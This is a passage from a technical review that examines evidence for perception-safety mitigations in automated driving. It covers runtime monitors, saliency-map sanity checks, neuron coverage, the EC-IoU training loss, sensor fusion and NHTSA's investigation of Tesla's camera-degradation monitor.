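This argument is much clearer than a general claim that the system detects unfamiliar inputs. It also shows that a monitor can increase one hazard while reducing another. If the safety cage misclassifies a pedestrian in an unusual costume as an outlier, SMIRK does not brake. Once the system has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, so the error is never corrected. This design is defensible for a driver-assistance system, where the driver is still watching the road, but failing to brake for an unfamiliar object could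 be fatal in a driverless car.

### What to demand of a monitor

A developer should report how many safety-relevant errors the monitor catches and how many correct outputs it discards, at a threshold fixed before the test. The test should contain familiar and unfamiliar frames in realistic proportions. An AUROC can help to choose between candidate monitors, but it summarizes performance across all thresholds, whereas a monitor in a car runs at only one.

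Results should also be reported separately for each triggering condition. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 monitors on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The table shows how well four of these monitors recognised five kinds of unfamiliar image, measured as AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Monitor | Random noise | Higher contrast | Inverted colours | Rotation | Japanese characters |
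|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 89 | 20 | 0 | 79 | 84 |
| Energy | 65 | 41 | 21 | 61 | 82 |
| Softmax confidence | 61 | 46 | 56 | 62 | 82 |
| MDS | 62 | 64 | 100 | 69 | 98 |

GradNorm was the best of all 19 monitors on noise, but it rated every inverted digit as more familiar than every ordinary one. Neither result is visible in its average of 54. Results on digits are weak evidence about roads, but a monitor for fog and darkness could similarly do well on one and fail on the other.

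Judging a monitor's delay requires both the time it takes to compute a score and the time left before harm. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) reports both for a monitor that predicts collisions from the interaction of a simulated car's software modules. The monitor takes 2.49 milliseconds per prediction, and its median warning time is between 2.8 and 4.2 seconds. Half of the warnings leave less time than the median, so a safety case also needs the share of warnings that leave enough time to stop. Zimmermann and colleagues give no timing for KGFP but warn that running two large networks adds considerable delay.

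Finally, the car needs a response that is safe even when the alarm is wrong. The lidar monitor in *TRIM* flags a whole frame without locating the missed object, so the car cannot steer around it. Even when the threshold is set to catch only half of the frames with misses, the monitor also flags 24% of the others. At two frames per second, that is about 1,460 false alarms an hour, or one every two and a half seconds. Its alarms might justify driving more slowly in a difficult area, but too many are false for them to trigger emergency braking.

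## Judging explainability methods and coverage testing

Heat maps, concept analysis and coverage measures give engineers information about a network, so they make perception safer only if engineers act on the findings. For example, a network may rely on the pole under a stop sign and therefore miss signs on walls. Engineers have to discover this dependence, recognise it as a fault and correct it, perhaps by adding pictures of signs on walls to the training data. They then have to test the network on new pictures to show that it misses fewer of these signs.

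Losses at each step multiply, so if a method reveals half of all faults, engineers recognise half of those, and half of the repairs work, engineers fix only one fault in eight. Willers and colleagues warn that explainability methods cannot provide an analytical safety evaluation, and that developers must also show that the explanations are trustworthy, which is difficult.

### How explanation methods work

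A heat map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to an output. *Grad-CAM*, a common method, uses the network's last convolutional layer, which outputs a set of coarse grids. Each grid $A^k$ records where in the image a certain visual feature occurs. The method calculates how much the score for a class rises, on average, when the values in that grid rise. With these averages as weights $\alpha_k$, the heat map is

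$$M=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr).$$

Suppose one grid responds to poles and has a weight of 2, while another responds to octagons and has a weight of 0.5. If each grid reaches 0.8 where its feature occurs, the heat map is 1.6 over the pole and 0.4 over the sign. An engineer would conclude that the network relies mainly on the pole.

Other methods work on individual pixels. The simplest shows the gradient, which is how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Guided Backprop also traces the gradient back through the network but sets negative values to zero on the way. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop result by the Grad-CAM map.

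Concept analysis starts from an idea that a person supplies. With TCAV, a well-known version, engineers might, for example, collect pictures of poles and find the direction in the network's internal features that separates them from other pictures. They then measure how often a small step in that direction raises the score for "stop sign".

For an object detector, engineers need a separate explanation for each detection. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no final box to explain, although engineers can still examine the candidate boxes it discarded.

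### Heat maps of networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer, starting at the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so its heat map for a picture of a bird should look very different from the trained network's.

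The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised. In a second experiment, the team trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

The maps that failed resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no trained network. They can look convincing because a neat outline of a pedestrian seems like a good reason to report a pedestrian.

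The tests also showed that visual inspection is unreliable. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, the bird remained recognisable in the map after the team randomised several blocks of layers. But the ranking of the pixels, from those that counted against the class to those that counted for it, no longer correlated with the original ranking. The choice of measure also matters, since by one measure of visual similarity Grad-CAM's maps stayed close to the originals too, although the team concluded that Grad-CAM passed.

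*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) repeated the randomisation test on three detectors, using 15 images. It gave higher scores to maps that were more sensitive to randomisation. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods tested, and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with the two versions of Integrated Gradients but only 1 with the two versions of Guided Backprop.

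Guided Backprop did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network lacks the units where the method discards negative values, so the method produces an ordinary gradient map. The paper describes a failure on Faster R-CNN in its captions but concludes in its text that every method passed. Developers would therefore have to run the test on their own detector and decide beforehand what counts as passing.

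Padmanabhan and colleagues also cite a modified test that Guided Backprop passes, so a failure may partly reflect the design of the test. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and the map can still mislead readers about why the network missed a sign.

### Whether people recognise the fault

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted known faults in classifiers and checked whether explanations exposed them. The classifiers estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, detected arthritis in X-rays of knees, or named dog breeds. For the faulty versions, the team added a cue (a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to all training images of one class.

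The team confirmed each fault by adding the cue to other images. They called a classifier faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images into the linked class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%. They then compared heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. In the table, a score of 1 would mean identical maps, and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. Each cell gives the faulty classifier's score first and the sound classifier's second.

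| Heat-map method | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it, but also when the classifier ignored it. For dog breeds, the two results are almost the same. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag could not tell which classifier had the fault. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

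If nobody suspects the tag, engineers may look only at images without one, where a heat map cannot highlight it. TCAV has a similar limit. It exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but the results for other concepts did not reveal the fault.

The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The team told only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median answers.

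| Participants saw | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who did not know about the cue, all three explanations lowered the median rating for the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, so Adebayo and colleagues are slightly harsh in concluding that none of them worked for this group. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the sound classifier a 3. Only people who knew about possible cues and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty classifier.

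Engineers who know their cameras and training data might do better than these participants. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues and argues that some may. Nobody repaired a classifier in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, so the evidence covers only recognising the fault. They mention a 2021 method by Plumb and others that identifies spurious patterns and then uses data augmentation to make the network rely on them less.

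The team's method for confirming its planted faults suggests a more direct check for engineers who already suspect that a detector relies on a particular cue. To test whether it relies on poles, for example, they can erase the poles from pictures of stop signs and count how many more signs it misses. This measures the size of the problem, and they can repeat the test after the repair.

### Detecting pedestrians by their body parts

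Developers can also build a network whose internal features correspond to things people can name. Unlike a heat map, this design changes the network's outputs, so comparing it with an ordinary network can show directly whether errors fall. Feifel made such comparisons in a doctoral dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

The network in the dissertation outlines heads, torsos, arms and legs as well as drawing boxes around pedestrians. It has a reference vector $x^l$ for each body part $l$. At each location in the image, it computes the squared distance between its features $z$ and that vector:

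$$\Delta_l=\sum_k (z_k-x_k^l)^2$$

Training pulls the features of arms towards the "arm" vector and pushes those of other body parts and the background away. The network labels a location as an arm if its features are close enough to this vector. An engineer can then see which parts the network has found and how closely they match the reference vectors.

The baseline network also outlines body parts but trains without these reference vectors. Feifel compared the two networks on synthetic street scenes. Cluster quality measures how well the features of each body part separate from the background, where 1 is best. The miss rates cover clearly visible pedestrians, and ghost detections are boxes unrelated to any pedestrian.

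| Measurement | Baseline | Body-part references |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster quality | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Missed within 24 m, at 0.1 ghost detections per image | 2.26% | 2.06% |
| Missed within 24 m, at 1 false detection of any kind per image | 1.73% | 1.92% |
| Missed at 24–48 m, at 0.1 ghost detections per image | 1.14% | 1.33% |
| Missed at 24–48 m, at 1 false detection of any kind per image | 0.90% | 1.38% |

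The internal features became much better organised, but the network did not clearly miss fewer people. The test images contain 2,083 clearly visible pedestrians within 24 metres. The new network missed about four fewer of them at one setting and four more at the other. Differences this small could easily come from random variation in training.

The new network improved all the detection measures with only one of the two feature extractors tested. With the other, most of the measures got slightly worse, although the text of the dissertation describes the network as better on all of them. The dissertation also uses cluster quality as evidence for a safety argument, but on these images cluster quality improved greatly without a consistent fall in missed pedestrians. It is therefore a proxy metric, and a safety argument that relies on it needs separate evidence linking it to safety-relevant errors.

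The results are more favourable when both versions are trained only on synthetic scenes and then run on real streets. With body-part references, the average miss rate fell from 11.7% to 10.0% for nearby pedestrians and from 19.7% to 17.5% for those farther away. Structured features may thus help a network cope with unfamiliar images.

Further training on unlabelled real images cut the nearby miss rate to 3.1%. Feifel did not report the same extra training for the baseline, so this result cannot be attributed entirely to the body-part references. A baseline trained on labelled real images missed only 0.2%.

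Another experiment suggests that improving detection does not always make a network easier to understand. Feifel let a network learn four reference vectors without assigning them to body parts. On real images, the average miss rate fell from 1.16% to 0.16% for nearby pedestrians but rose from 3.07% to 3.66% for those farther away. When Feifel looked at the pedestrians closest to each vector, it was hard to tell how the vectors differed.

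### Neuron coverage

In ordinary software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests execute. This says little about a neural network, which runs the same code for almost every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units (neurons) whose activation $a_n$ exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{\bigl|\{n\in N:\ a_n(x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}\bigr|}{|N|}$$

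Here $T$ is the set of tests and $N$ the set of neurons. Coverage is meant to evaluate a whole set of tests, while some runtime monitors use the same neuron activity to assess a single image.

In a network with six neurons, a picture of a sunny street might activate neurons 1, 2 and 4, and a foggy one 2 and 5. Together they activate four of the six neurons, so coverage is 67%. Another foggy picture that activates 2 and 5 does not raise coverage, even if the network misses a pedestrian in it. A picture of random noise might activate 3 and 6 and raise coverage to 100%, although a car's camera would never record such a scene.

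Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults. They generated 2,095 sets of 100 images each for eight networks. Six of the networks classified digits or small photographs, and two predicted steering angles from road images. The researchers altered the images with two attack algorithms, to which they added a term that rewards higher coverage. They counted a fault when a network gave a wrong output on an altered image.

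Of 64 correlations between coverage and the share of faults found, only two were strong and positive, both from the same digit classifier, and 33 were negative. For the steering networks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The team also found that two earlier coverage-guided tools, including *DeepXplore*, had turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer.

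These results are good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests. They are weaker evidence about using it to choose among real photographs, because every fault came from an attack. The attacks succeeded in 65% of cases without the coverage term and in only 35% when that term had its greatest weight. Some of the negative correlations may therefore arise because an attack that must also raise coverage has less freedom to cause an error. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation but do not claim that coverage is useless.

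Coverage-guided tools find faults, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this is probably because they also search for adversarial inputs, rather than because of coverage. To separate the two effects, a study would have to run the same search with and without the coverage target.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, generated tests with a coverage-guided tool, retrained networks on them and measured the networks' quality. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), quality did not rise in line with coverage, and the tool was less effective than a standard adversarial attack.

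Later coverage measures are meant to capture more of what happens inside the network, but they can have basic problems too. Neural Coverage, a leading measure from 2023, is based on how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

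Neural Coverage avoids this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of +5 and −5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5. If those two come last, the score stays at 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to state what percentage of possible coverage the tests achieve.

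Kim and colleagues describe one more promising alternative, Input Domain Coverage, which measures how well the tests cover combinations of features in the images themselves. It has correlated strongly with finding faults.

### Testing known hard conditions

Engineers can also start with the conditions in which the car has to work. Willers and colleagues suggest identifying test cases with HAZOP, a standard procedure for systematically finding how a system can go wrong. Other researchers have used it to compile a catalogue of critical situations for computer vision. Engineers can then use search-based testing to look for particularly difficult combinations of conditions, such as low sun on a wet road.

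The result is a count of errors under a named condition, so engineers can see that there is a problem without interpreting a heat map. For example, the experiments with generated night scenes measured misses on real night images before and after retraining, so they covered finding the fault, repairing it and testing the repair. An explanation can still help when the cause is unclear. If a detector misses many signs at night, heat maps might suggest that it relies on colour, and engineers could check this with greyscale daytime images.

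Targeted tests cover only foreseeable conditions, so developers also need field tests. A set of difficult images cannot directly show how often a detector fails in normal use either. Suppose engineers test 500 signs in fog and 500 in clear weather, and the detector misses 10 and 1 of them. The miss rate for the whole set is 1.1%. If only 5% of the signs on the road are in fog, the expected rate in use is

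$$0.05\times2\%+0.95\times0.2\%=0.29\%.$$

For a claim about signs in fog, the relevant figure is still 2%.

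## Evidence from simulated driving and from vehicles in use

A detector that misses 1% of stop signs in fog instead of 2% won't necessarily halve the number of stop signs a car runs. Tracking, sensor fusion, planning and braking come between the detector's output and the car's behaviour. They cancel some errors and make others worse, so an improvement in perception can have no effect on driving or a disproportionately large one.

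### From a late detection to a collision

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) has a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 18.75 metres to stop, so it will stop in time if it detects the obstacle within 0.75 seconds. The table shows three hypothetical mitigations that each make detection faster.

| Delay without the mitigation | Delay with it | Outcome without it | Outcome with it |
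|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 0.1 s | Car stops | Car stops |
| 0.9 s | 0.7 s | Impact at 19 km/h | Car stops |
| 1.9 s | 1.5 s | Impact at 52 km/h | Impact at 42 km/h |

The first mitigation saves the most time but prevents no collision, because the car could already stop despite the delay. The second saves only a third as much time but prevents a collision. The third also prevents no collision, although the slower impact would do less damage.

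Software that uses the detector's output can also enlarge an error. A planner needs the speeds of other road users, which can be calculated from their change in position. If a detector places a car half a metre too far away in one frame and correctly in the next, a tenth of a second later, the car seems to be approaching 5 m/s faster than it is. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but delays the response when a car does brake. Similarly, a tracker that keeps a real object through nine missed frames can keep a false detection for just as long.

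Developers can also use up the gain from better detection by letting the car drive faster. If they raise its speed from 15 to 18 m/s, the stopping distance rises to 27 metres, and the detector can be no more than 0.17 seconds late.

### Replayed recordings and closed-loop simulation

In a replay test, also called an open-loop test, the software processes recorded sensor data and plans a path, but the plan doesn't affect the next image, which comes from the recording of a human driver's trip. In a closed-loop simulation, the simulated car follows the planned path, and the simulator generates the car's next sensor data accordingly.

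Suppose the human driver in the recording starts braking gently at once for the obstacle 30 metres ahead, but the detector misses it for one second. When the detector finds the obstacle, the recorded car has slowed to 12 m/s and has 16.5 metres left, so it can still stop. In a closed loop, the car would still be travelling at 15 m/s with only 15 metres left, and would hit the obstacle at 24 km/h.

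A replay test can count every planned path that runs through the obstacle as a collision. At ten frames per second, the one-second miss counts as ten collisions. If a mitigation shortens the miss to half a second, the count falls only to five, even though in a closed loop the car now stops in time. Shortening the miss to a tenth of a second would cut the count to one without preventing any more crashes.

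Closed-loop tests also have limits. A simulator has to imitate the sensors and the behaviour of other road users, and some tests leave out part of the chain from sensing to driving. The stop-sign attack study deleted detections at random instead of running the detector on simulated images, and the simulated car in the uncertainty study did not react to alarms.

### Training that penalises the most dangerous box errors

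A predicted bounding box that places a truck a metre too far away is more dangerous than one that places it a metre too near, because the car may plan to drive into the space the truck's rear end occupies. Ordinary intersection over union (IoU) gives both errors the same score. Liao and colleagues therefore trained detectors with *ego-centric IoU* (EC-IoU), which gives more weight to the parts of an object closest to the car.

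Seen from above, let $G$ be the true box and $P$ the predicted one. Each point of $G$ gets the weight

$$\omega(x,y)=\left(\frac{\rho_G}{\rho(x,y)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\rho_G$ is the distance from the car to the centre of the true box and $\rho(x,y)$ is the distance to the point. The weighted area $W(D)$ of a region $D$ is the sum of these weights over the region, and $A$ is the ordinary area. Then

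$$\text{EC-IoU}(P,G)=\frac{W(P\cap G)}{W(G)+A(P)-A(P\cap G)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, every weight is 1 and the formula gives ordinary IoU. Larger values put more emphasis on the near side.

Suppose a car 4 metres long is straight ahead, extending from 8 to 12 metres away. The scores below are for two misplaced boxes as long as the car, ignoring width.

| Predicted box | IoU | EC-IoU, $\alpha=2$ | EC-IoU, $\alpha=4$ |
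|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre too near | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 1 metre too far | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Training with this measure pushes the network towards the safer error. Calculating weighted areas exactly would be slow, so the team multiplies each region's area by the geometric mean of the weights at its corners, which adds negligible computing time. The measure compares a predicted box with a true one, so it can improve badly placed boxes but doesn't directly help with objects that have no predicted box.

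The team first applied the EC-IoU loss to two camera-based detectors. They gave two versions of each detector the same amount of extra training, one with the original loss and one with EC-IoU, and averaged three runs of each version. The safety metric that had correlated best with simulated collisions rose from 64.2 to 65.4 for one detector and from 64.1 to 64.8 for the other.

The more important experiment used SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that learns detection, tracking, prediction and planning together. Its original detection loss penalises errors in the box coordinates, and the team added the EC-IoU loss to it:

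$$L_{\text{det}}=L_{\ell_1}+L_{\text{EC-IoU},\alpha}$$

Everything else in the training stayed the same. The table shows averages over ten training runs on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives.

| Measurement | Original loss | With EC-IoU, $\alpha=2$ | With EC-IoU, $\alpha=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate of planned paths | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |
| Nuscenes detection score | 52.43 | 51.68 | 51.46 |
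| IoU | 43.97 | 43.67 | 43.51 |
| EC-IoU | 42.46 | 43.15 | 43.25 |
| Tracking accuracy | 36.97 | 36.47 | 36.23 |
| Distance from the human driver's path | 0.59 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |

The collision rate fell by 29.7% with the stronger weighting, but standard detection and tracking scores got slightly worse. A developer choosing by detection score would therefore have rejected the version with the fewest collisions. In one recorded scene where another vehicle cuts in, the new version slowed earlier and then accelerated more decisively, much like the human driver.

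This is one of the few direct comparisons of planning with and without a perception mitigation, and it uses more training runs than most studies, with ten per version. However, the team counted collisions by checking planned paths against recorded traffic, so a plan could not affect where the car went next or how other drivers behaved. Nobody has yet shown that the reduction of nearly 30% holds in a closed loop.

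The absolute difference in rates is also small, at 0.033 percentage points, or about one planned path in 3,000. The nuScenes validation set has roughly 6,000 frames, which would mean about seven colliding paths per run with the original loss and five with the new one. Repeating the training averages out differences between networks, but every network is tested on the same few difficult situations, so a different set of recordings could give a noticeably different percentage.

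It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from weighting the near side. The original SparseDrive has no overlap loss, and the team did not test a version with ordinary IoU added, although this would only have required setting $\alpha$ to zero. The further improvement from $\alpha=2$ to $\alpha=4$ suggests that the weighting matters.

### Better detections in slightly the wrong place

Liao and colleagues used the same measure to examine *cooperative perception*, in which a car combines its own sensor data with data from roadside sensors. Roadside cameras and lidar can detect objects that a parked lorry hides from the car. The test data come from an intersection in Garching, near Munich.

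The table gives mean average precision in per cent for objects visible from the car. The safety-weighted score applies the same thresholds to EC-IoU instead of IoU to decide whether a detection is correct.

| Sensors | Car only, ordinary | Car only, safety-weighted | Car and roadside, ordinary | Car and roadside, safety-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 28.6 | 31.0 | 54.1 | 43.3 |
| Lidar | 57.0 | 55.1 | 67.5 | 55.8 |
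| Camera and lidar | 61.9 | 60.9 | 71.1 | 68.4 |

Roadside data improved every score, but the models that used them tended to place objects slightly too far from the car. For lidar, this bias reduced the gain from 10.5 points on the ordinary score to 0.7 on the safety-weighted score. For camera and lidar together, the gain fell only from 9.2 points to 7.5. Liao and colleagues suggest that training with EC-IoU could correct the bias, but they have not tested this.

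They also estimate what the remaining gain would mean for collisions. They assume that an intersection has 10.95 collisions a year with human drivers and that automated vehicles would halve this to 5.48. Roadside data would then cut it to 2.67. The second step comes from a formula, not from a simulation or from traffic data. With the values they chose, it reduces to

$$\text{collisions avoided}=0.8\times\frac{\sqrt{\mu}}{5}\times7.5=1.2\sqrt{\mu},$$

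where $\mu$ is the yearly number of collisions without roadside data.

The 0.8 is an assumed correlation between perception score and collision rate, and $\sqrt{\mu}$ is how much yearly collision counts vary by chance. This variation does not measure how many collisions a better detector would prevent. The formula also fails at low collision rates. It predicts that roadside data would prevent all collisions at a rate of 1.44 a year, and 1.2 collisions at a rate of one a year. The paper acknowledges that the estimate depends on strong assumptions, and a safety case should not use it.

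### Whether another sensor prevents misses

The same table gives some evidence on redundant sensors. When the car used only its own sensors, the safety-weighted score was 31.0 with a camera, 55.1 with lidar and 60.9 with both, so adding lidar to a camera helped far more than adding a camera to lidar. These are average-precision scores at a single intersection, and they do not separate good weather from bad.

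They also do not show what happens when a sensor fails. The lidar-only score comes from a model configured for lidar alone. A model that has learned to combine both sensors may score lower if its camera fails, because it has come to depend on the camera. To find out, developers would have to test the combined model with each sensor switched off in turn.

Fusion does not always reduce misses, even when all sensors work. In Kaul and colleagues' tests, the pipeline that combined lidar with a camera had more critical misses than the one with lidar alone. The result depends on how the software combines the sensors' outputs. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 10% of pedestrians and radar misses 20%, and that the misses are unrelated. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it misses 2%. If it brakes only when both do, it misses 28%, which is worse than either sensor alone. The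 first rule also lets through false detections from either sensor, while the second filters most of them out. Real misses are often related, which makes the 2% too optimistic.

Adding a sensor helps with some causes of error more than others. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) list backup sensors as a remedy for hardware faults such as defective pixels, but say they cannot handle familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as an overturned truck. That limit is convincing for a second camera whose network learned from similar images, but less so for lidar or radar, which can detect a solid object blocking the lane even if no network recognises it as a truck.

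Such a signal is hard to act on. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simple laser sensor cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and that a car that stopped for everything the laser detected would be too cautious to be useful. A second sensor can therefore be good at confirming that an obstacle exists but still be a poor replacement for the camera network.

### Tesla's system for detecting degraded cameras

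In mid-2021, Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a *degradation detection system*, meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. The driver must supervise the car at all times while using Tesla's driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD).

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes of these cars in sun glare, fog and airborne dust since October 2024. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA had announced neither by early December 2026.

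The case described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) includes nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it had reviewed, the agency found that the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. So the perception network and the monitor meant to guard against its errors failed in the same conditions.

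Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported to NHTSA a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, an earlier alert would have prevented the crash only if the driver had reacted in time. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and the updated version, and it was reviewing six further incidents.

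These crashes are serious evidence that the monitor can fail in ordinary conditions, but they don't show how often it fails. If the system warns a driver about fog and the driver takes over, there is no crash to investigate. Nine crashes could come from a monitor that misses half of all dangerous situations or from one that misses very few. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, so there may have been more than nine.

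The agency has asked for much of the missing information. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, it requests the following for the original monitor and a version called "Vision Failsafe Ranker":

- how many degraded and normal scenes each version classified correctly and incorrectly, and at what threshold
- how many training and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust

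It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. Tesla must state the crash reduction it expected from each relevant software change and the reduction it achieved. Published studies of monitors rarely report all of this.

The request also covers changes to how the monitor warns drivers. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Fewer drivers might then notice the warning, even if the monitor recognised fog as well as before.

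NHTSA also asks for the test records behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Those records might show what radar contributed in poor visibility, which would be valuable evidence on redundancy, but the document's title alone does not show this.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include those on the individual crashes, on the effect of each software change and on "Radar Saves Us".

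Also on 2 July 2026, NHTSA closed a 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This suggests that false braking in these cars seldom led to demonstrable harm, but not that it was rare. In its information request on poor visibility, NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking in such conditions led to more misses.

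### Why fleet crash rates rarely isolate a mitigation

A company with millions of cars might seem able to settle such questions by comparing crash rates. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), US Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal describe why Tesla's published comparisons cannot do so. Their criticisms draw largely on an investigation by Reuters:

- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed but compared them with national figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder ones.
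- It compared its cars with the average car on US roads, which is much older and has fewer modern safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the software was active within the last five seconds, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A driver who takes over six seconds before a crash because the software made a mistake would drop out of Tesla's count.
- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, so some of the worst crashes may be missing.

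The senators were arguing for stricter reporting rules and did not calculate a corrected crash rate. But all four choices would tend to make FSD look safer, so the errors do not cancel out.

Even a fair crash rate for FSD would not show whether the degradation monitor works. The rate covers the whole system, including the driver, and an update may change the detector, the planner, the monitor and the alerts at once. If crashes fall after an update in March, the cause may be a better monitor or less fog than in winter.

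The number of miles driven in fog is also unknown, so a crash rate in fog cannot be calculated. Senator Markey's office notes that the federal reporting rule does not require companies to submit any mileage. The information request to Tesla covers mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility.

Crashes in any one condition are also too rare to show an effect quickly. By the statistical standard used earlier for missed stop signs, detecting a 30% reduction over equal distances takes about 150 crashes without the mitigation and 100 with it, but NHTSA has only nine. To measure a new monitor's effect, a company could instead send it to a randomly chosen half of its cars a month before the rest, with no other changes. Both halves would drive through the same fog, and engineers could compare how early the alerts came and how often drivers had to brake hard, which is far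 more common than crashing.

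## Combining mitigations in a safety case

Crashes are too rare to show what one mitigation contributes, so developers have to argue from smaller pieces of evidence, such as miss rates, monitor tests and records of how they collected their data. A safety case combines these into one argument. That argument can be weaker than each piece of evidence, because a result measured for one component may not hold when that component works alongside others.

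### What each kind of evidence can support

Evidence about a perception network falls into four groups.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it supports | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error rates | The network misses 1% of nearby pedestrians in a test | The error rate in conditions like those of the test | Whether the road resembles the test |
| Tests for particular weaknesses | Miss rates in fog, with blur or with unusual clothing | How far the measured rate holds when conditions change | Weaknesses that nobody tested for |
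| Records of development measures | Label checks, data coverage, augmentation | Engineers applied the measure carefully | Whether errors became rarer as a result |
| Tests of measures used while driving | The share of misses that a monitor catches | How many of the remaining errors the car can respond to | Whether the monitor and the network fail together |

Most mitigations in the published tables are development measures. Teams often don't test the effect of each measure separately, so their safety case can claim only that they applied it properly. Comparing perception errors with and without the measure would provide evidence of whether it reduces them.

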